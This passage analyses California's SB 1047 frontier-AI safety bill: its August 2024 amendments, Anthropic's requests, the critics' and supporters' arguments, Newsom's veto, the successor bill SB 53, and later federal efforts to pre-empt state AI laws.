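The amendments required developers to publish their protocols instead of only filing them with the Division. Developers could redact only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version.

Outside audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have to publish the reports, again with redactions. The agency's rules for auditors would be binding, whereas the Division would only have offered advice. But the agency had until January 2027 to issue the rules, so the first year of audits might have taken place without them. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important in a report could be fined.

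The amendments also narrowed the exception for public information to what an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. Calvin gave the example of a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a way to make and release a biological weapon. The resulting harm would still count even if the papers were public.

### How much Anthropic got

These are Anthropic's main requests and what happened to them:

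| Request of 23 July | Result | In the amended bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop uniform pricing | Met | Rule removed |
| Drop perjury | Met | Ordinary statement to the Attorney General |
| Count a protocol's quality when judging reasonable care | Met | One of the listed factors |
| Have developers publish redacted protocols | Met | Attorney General can also see the full version |
| Abolish the Division and let the agency only raise thresholds | Partly met | Agency also issues guidance and audit rules |
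| Limit pre-harm enforcement | Partly met | Most fines need harm or imminent risk; injunctions don't |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly met | $10 million, whatever the original cost |
| Remove whistleblower duties for contractors | Partly met | Contractors can rely on the developer's reporting process |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Refused | Checks stay |
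| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Refused | 72 hours stays |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused | Category stays |

In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill halfway between the original and its own proposal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but that the company was not certain. He thought serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away, and that companies like his could manage compliance. He did not say that Anthropic supported the bill. In July, the company had promised support only if the committee made all the changes Anthropic had proposed.

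Amodei's most substantial worry was about audits. The agency's safety guidance was optional, but the agency would also write binding rules for the auditors, who would judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. If auditors used the guidance as a checklist, developers would find it hard to ignore. Amodei thought the bill probably wouldn't work this way, but found the wording ambiguous.

He also worried that the Attorney General "retains" broad power to seek injunctions before any harm occurs. The worry was reasonable, but "retains" was wrong, because the July version allowed injunctions only in cases of harm or imminent risk. On this point, the amendments moved the bill away from what Anthropic wanted.

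### Two invented cases

Suppose a startup spends $4 million fine-tuning an open-weight covered model, and a criminal uses the startup's version in a cyberattack that does $600 million of damage to a power grid. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, $4 million buys 4 × 10^24 operations, about 13% of the fine-tuning threshold, so the startup would have had no duties as a developer under either the July or the amended version. Under the July version, however, the same spending would have made it a developer once computing became 7.5 times cheaper, while under the amended version no fall in computing prices would have done so. The attack's victims could still have sued the startup under ordinary law.

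Under the July version, the Attorney General could have fined the original developer for a protocol that gave no reasonable assurance about modified copies, without showing that this failure led to the attack. Under the amended version, the state would have to show a violation, such as a lack of reasonable care, and that the violation caused harm or created an imminent risk. If the original model had cost $200 million in computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $20 million, plus any damages.

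Under the final wording, a fine-tuned copy is a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this means the original developer's duties about derivatives would not apply to the startup's $4 million version. This looks like a drafting mistake. Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for cheaper fine-tunes. That reading fits the bill's purpose much better, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally, but the developer's lawyers would surely have argued for the literal reading.

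In the second case, a large developer promises in its protocol to test whether a model can help make biological weapons. It skips the test and releases the model in 2026, and no harm follows. The July and August versions both required developers to implement their protocols as written, so skipping the test violates either one. Under the July version, if the model had cost $200 million in computing power, the state could have sought a penalty of up to $20 million, but it could have sought an injunction only if there was an imminent risk. An executive who knowingly made a false certification that the company had complied would have committed perjury.

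Under the amended version, a developer that skipped the test could be fined only if skipping it created an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could ask a court to make the developer run the test, or to stop the model's use until the developer ran it. The state would also be more likely to learn about the skipped test, because the developer would need an outside audit that year. If the model later caused harm, the skipped test would count against the developer.

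The committee may have given up more on enforcement than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic was willing to let the state act against a company that failed to implement its own protocol, though it did not specify the penalty. The amended bill left an injunction as the main remedy. A company in a hurry might risk one, since it would probably be ordered to do what it had already promised.

### Two of Mowshowitz's claims

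Mowshowitz thought many of the amendments were clear improvements and others were compromises that weakened the bill's protections somewhat to meet objections. He defended the amended bill largely on the grounds that it could never apply to a model costing less than $100 million and that it held developers to a standard the law already imposed.

The claim about cost is right if "cost" is used as the bill defines it. As before, only a new law could change the $100 million limit, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation. The bill counted only the cost of computing power, at average cloud prices when training began. A company with its own cheap chips might spend $70 million on a training run that would cost $110 million in the cloud, and the model would be covered if it also passed the operations threshold. Salaries and data did not count, so a project with a total budget of $150 million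 might not be covered. Someone who spent just over $10 million fine-tuning a model that was already covered could also become a developer. Mowshowitz included that exception in his guide.

The agency could still legally raise or lower the operations threshold, but Mowshowitz thought lowering it would matter little in practice. He expected 10^26 operations to cost well under $100 million by 2027, so the dollar limit would still exclude models trained with fewer operations. His reasoning is sound as long as computing keeps getting cheaper.

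The claim about reasonable care is true of the general standard. Ordinary negligence law already requires people and companies to take reasonable care, and they may have to pay for foreseeable harm if they don't. Mowshowitz went further, predicting that a careless developer whose model contributed to a catastrophe would probably "lose big" under existing law. That was less certain, because courts would first have to decide how far a developer is responsible for what a criminal does with its model, and Anthropic's laptop example shows why they might hesitate. Anthropic described the bill as strengthening existing law as well as clarifying it.

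The bill's larger additions to existing law applied before any harm. It required companies to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor and report a stolen model within 72 hours, which negligence law doesn't, and it gave the Attorney General clear authority to sue. It also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers, and let courts look past corporate structures set up to avoid paying. Mowshowitz considered transparency the main change, and he was probably right. Without the bill, a victim's lawyers might have had to wait for a lawsuit to learn what a developer had tested, and if the developer had kept no records, they might never have found out.

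## The case against the bill, the replies and the outcome

### The two sides

Technology companies, investors and some of California's Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz and other venture investors campaigned against it, as did Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI came out against it on 21 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) also lists Mozilla, which makes open-source software, among the opponents.

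Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. On 15 August, the day of the amendments, Lofgren and seven other California House Democrats asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. A day later, Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "more harmful than helpful" in a statement copied by Longterm Wiki. Politico suggested a family motive, since Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat, but Pelosi told KQED that the bill had nothing to do with elections.

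The best-known supporters were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who wrote to state leaders on 7 August. Elon Musk backed the bill later that month, though he called the decision "a tough call" and the bill would probably have applied to his company xAI.

### Whether safety testing was ready

Lofgren thought the science was too immature to legislate on. In her first letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that developers had no standardized test to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. Yet the bill based liability partly on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had not finished. She also saw little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of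 discrimination, misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes, which the bill largely did not address.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) conceded that NIST's guidance wasn't final. But the agency had published a detailed draft in July, and the largest developers had already promised the White House and governments meeting in Seoul that they would test for such dangers. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for completely clear standards. California usually deals with the other harms in separate bills, and about 30 AI bills were still moving through the legislature, including several on deepfakes and one on discrimination.

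Wiener's list of bills fully answers the complaint about neglected harms. His reply on testing is weaker, because it relies on a draft rather than a finished standard, and on a promise to run tests that may not work. The evidence of danger was also thin, but Wiener did cite an expert who had tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons and thought such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good".

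In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought some could emerge within years. They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should have no problem being accountable for them. But even a company whose models were harmless would have to pay for tests, lawyers and auditors.

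The amendments partly answered Lofgren's objection, since a court applying the new standard would have been unlikely to fault a developer for not running a test that did not yet exist. The audits were a harder problem, because from 2026 outside auditors would have had to judge developers' precautions with few agreed standards.

### Open-weight models and small companies

Small companies and universities can't afford to train the most advanced models, and can use some of them only because larger companies publish the weights. Lofgren feared that developers would stop publishing if they were held responsible for what others did with their models. She also objected to "kill switches", arguing that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the bill would also harm students and researchers,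 according to CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024). Recent advice from a federal agency gave Lofgren some support. It recommended monitoring open-weight models and not restricting them for the time being.

Wiener pointed out that the objection to kill switches was out of date, because the privacy committee had narrowed the shutdown rule in June. Business groups still objected to kill switches on 6 September, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024). The final bill still required a shutdown capability, but only for models that developers could in most cases have shut down anyway.

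The worry about publishing model weights was more serious, and the amendments only partly resolved it, through the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the narrower responsibility for misuse. According to *AI #77*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had wanted a threshold based on cost and agreed that the changes addressed his main concerns.

A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and others can cheaply train away the safeguards. If tests showed that a covered model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, reasonable care would probably have meant keeping the weights private, which is what the bill's supporters wanted. Opponents could fairly say that the bill would restrict open release, though only for a kind of model that, by their own account, nobody had yet shown to exist.

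Lofgren also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California, as Meta had recently withheld some from Europe. Neither step would have helped a large company much, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Meta would have had to leave the California market to escape it. But if a foreign laboratory with no business in California published a dangerous model that Californians could download, the state could do little about it.

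Anna Eshoo, who represented another Silicon Valley district, joined Lofgren in writing a second letter, to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might gain influence over the rules and use it to protect their position. Mowshowitz was "so sick of hearing" this about a bill that Google, Microsoft, Meta and IBM all opposed. The companies' opposition is good evidence that they didn't expect to profit from the bill, but they might still have learned to, since companies sometimes come to dominate regulators they never wanted.

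### Responsibility for other people's misuse

In its veto request, the Chamber also accused the bill of "imposing untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". This was wrong about the amended text, because reasonable care is a test of fault. Before the amendments, Bengio and colleagues had pointed out that the bill did not make companies strictly liable, meaning liable without fault.

Another coalition made a better argument on 27 August, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). Its members accepted that supporters had adopted the amendments in good faith, but thought no amendment could fix the bill's fundamental problem, which was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". The law usually punishes the person who commits a crime, not the maker of a general-purpose tool used to commit it. An AI model is about as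 general as a tool can be, and its knowledge of chemistry may help a poisoner as well as a student.

Punishment comes only after the attack, which is very late for harms on the scale the bill covered, and the attacker may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Often only the developer can add safeguards beforehand. Whether that justifies a legal duty depends largely on how likely such attacks are and how well the safeguards work, both of which are part of the dispute about the science.

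Lofgren and Eshoo proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These controls are sensible, since an attacker needs materials as well as advice, but they would not address cyberattacks, which the bill also covered and which don't require such tools. The bill would not have stopped Congress from adopting these controls as well.

### A matter for Congress

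Lofgren and Eshoo had fought to protect California's privacy and clean-air laws from federal interference, but they thought states should defer to Washington on AI because the national interest was so large. The United States was competing with China, they argued, and only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries. Amending the bill could not resolve this objection, because it applied to any California law on AI.

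Wiener replied that Congress didn't act. Apart from the law against TikTok, he wrote, it had passed no major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks. California had stepped in on privacy, social media and net neutrality. Bengio and colleagues would also have preferred federal rules, but saw Congress as gridlocked and federal agencies as weakened by a recent Supreme Court decision. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, found it surprising that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI were trying to obstruct a state.

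One national rule would be simpler than fifty state ones, and it could cover companies that do no business in California. That is an argument for passing a federal law, but a much weaker one for vetoing a state law when no federal one is in sight. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the members who had opposed the bill to pass the parts they liked, such as whistleblower protections, in Congress, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

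### Whether the signers understood their letter

Mowshowitz called the letter of 15 August full of false industry talking points and wrote that its eight signers could not have understood it and still thought it accurate. He also inferred, without offering evidence, that many more of California's 52 representatives must have refused to sign.

The second letter from Lofgren and Eshoo, dated 19 August, is hard to reconcile with his charge, because it distinguishes the bill's good provisions from its bad ones, which suggests that they understood it. They acknowledged that the committee had amended the bill substantially and praised its author for "great improvements", especially the new public reporting. They supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but still thought the Legislature should reject the bill because it lacked a sound basis in evidence and would push developers towards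 closed models. The Science Committee's Democratic staff had written them a memo on the amendments, and Lofgren and Eshoo cited fifteen committee hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus.

They also left out some of the earlier errors. Lofgren had complained about kill switches in her letter of 7 August, but the letter of 19 August does not mention them, perhaps partly because of Wiener's correction.

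The second letter has its own faults. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that a statistical analysis had "debunked" claims of emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The paper they cited argued that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the tests. Even if that is right, an ability that develops gradually can still be dangerous. Lofgren and Eshoo also referred to improvements made "yesterday", so they probably wrote at least part of the letter on 16 August, three days before the amended text came out.

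Mowshowitz was right that the bill's opponents in Congress got some details wrong, but he was probably wrong about what Lofgren and Eshoo believed. Their main objections did not depend on those details, and they repeated those objections after the amendments. The letter is weaker evidence of what the other six signers believed, since they may have relied on Lofgren's expertise, as members of Congress often do.

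### What the public wanted

Mowshowitz also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation. Respondents wanted enforcement before any harm occurred, not after a catastrophe, by 69% to 17%. They also opposed Anthropic's proposed amendments. Mowshowitz warned that the source might be biased and that readers should check the wording, but he found this question's wording "quite fair". He linked to the full results but did not quote the question or give the number of respondents.

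Even a fair question of this kind favours one answer, since few people would choose to wait for a catastrophe. The question also leaves out the choice the committee faced, between fines and injunctions as the remedy before harm. Mowshowitz himself thought the public would support AI rules "without knowing whether they are designed well". If so, the poll is decent evidence that Californians wanted some regulation, but weak evidence of support for any particular clause. The poll was also awkward for supporters of the amended bill, which now contained many of the changes respondents had disliked.

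### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the *Assembly Journal* (California State Assembly, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported 41 to 9, probably an early count, since a bill needs 41 votes to pass and members can add theirs later the same day. Seven Democrats voted against the bill, so the party was less united than in the spring. Speaker Rivas, whom Lofgren and Eshoo had asked to stop the bill, voted for it. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day and sent the bill to the governor.

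Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks, while a small one making critical decisions would face none.

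Most of the bill's opponents had complained that it would burden too many people, but Newsom's first argument implies that it covered too few. He had a point about small models, and the Assembly's privacy committee had also worried that a cheap but dangerous model could fall outside the bill. But the veto did nothing to regulate small models, and a law that covered only some dangerous models would still have covered more than no law.

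His second argument suits harms such as discrimination in hiring, where the risk depends on how a model is used. It works less well for the harms this bill covers, because the same model can answer customers' questions and help with a cyberattack, and its developer can't know in advance which uses people will find.

Newsom rejected two of the opponents' other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Lofgren praised the veto the same day in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that the issue should be handled at the federal level.

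### SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of academics, with Li among its leaders, to advise on rules for the most advanced models. Wiener started again with a smaller bill, SB 53. In July 2025 it was still mainly about whistleblowers and CalCompute, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). These were the two parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren had supported from the start. The advisers' report in June had recommended more openness from developers, and Wiener added requirements for them to publish safety plans and report incidents. Anthropic endorsed the amended bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

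SB 53 kept most of the disclosure rules in the amended SB 1047 and dropped most of the duties to make models safe:

| Amended SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- |
| Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Same number of operations, no cost threshold; the main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety and security protocol | Kept, as a "frontier AI framework" |
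| Incident reports within 72 hours | Kept, but within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protections | Kept in narrower form |
| CalCompute | Kept, as a plan for a consortium to develop |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audits | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Dropped |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Dropped |
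| Fines of up to 10% of training cost, then 30%, mostly after harm or imminent risk | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, with no harm required |

SB 53 is stricter on enforcement than the amended SB 1047 in one way. If a large developer skips a safety test that it promised in its published plan, the Attorney General can seek a fine for the broken promise alone, whereas SB 1047 also required harm or an imminent risk. Both this rule and the 15-day deadline are close to what Anthropic had offered to accept in July 2024. But a $1 million fine is very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and SB 53 lets the company decide what to promise.

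### Attempts to override state laws

Congress soon considered blocking state AI laws without passing a federal safety law to replace them. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing these laws to a budget bill. More than 30 California legislators from both parties wrote to House leaders to object, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). The House passed the bill with the moratorium, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

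The proposed moratorium came back in November, when supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and the White House drafted an executive order with a similar purpose. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat in the House, led a letter opposing both. She and her colleagues urged Congress to reject the moratorium and objected to making federal broadband money depend on a state's AI laws.

California Democrats could consistently oppose both SB 1047 in 2024 and a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, because opposing one state law doesn't mean wanting to block them all. But the proposed moratorium weakened the case for leaving AI safety to Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo had asked California to defer to federal legislation, and a year later the main federal proposal would have left large developers with no binding state or federal safety rules.

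Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and making some of the broadband money depend on a state's AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.
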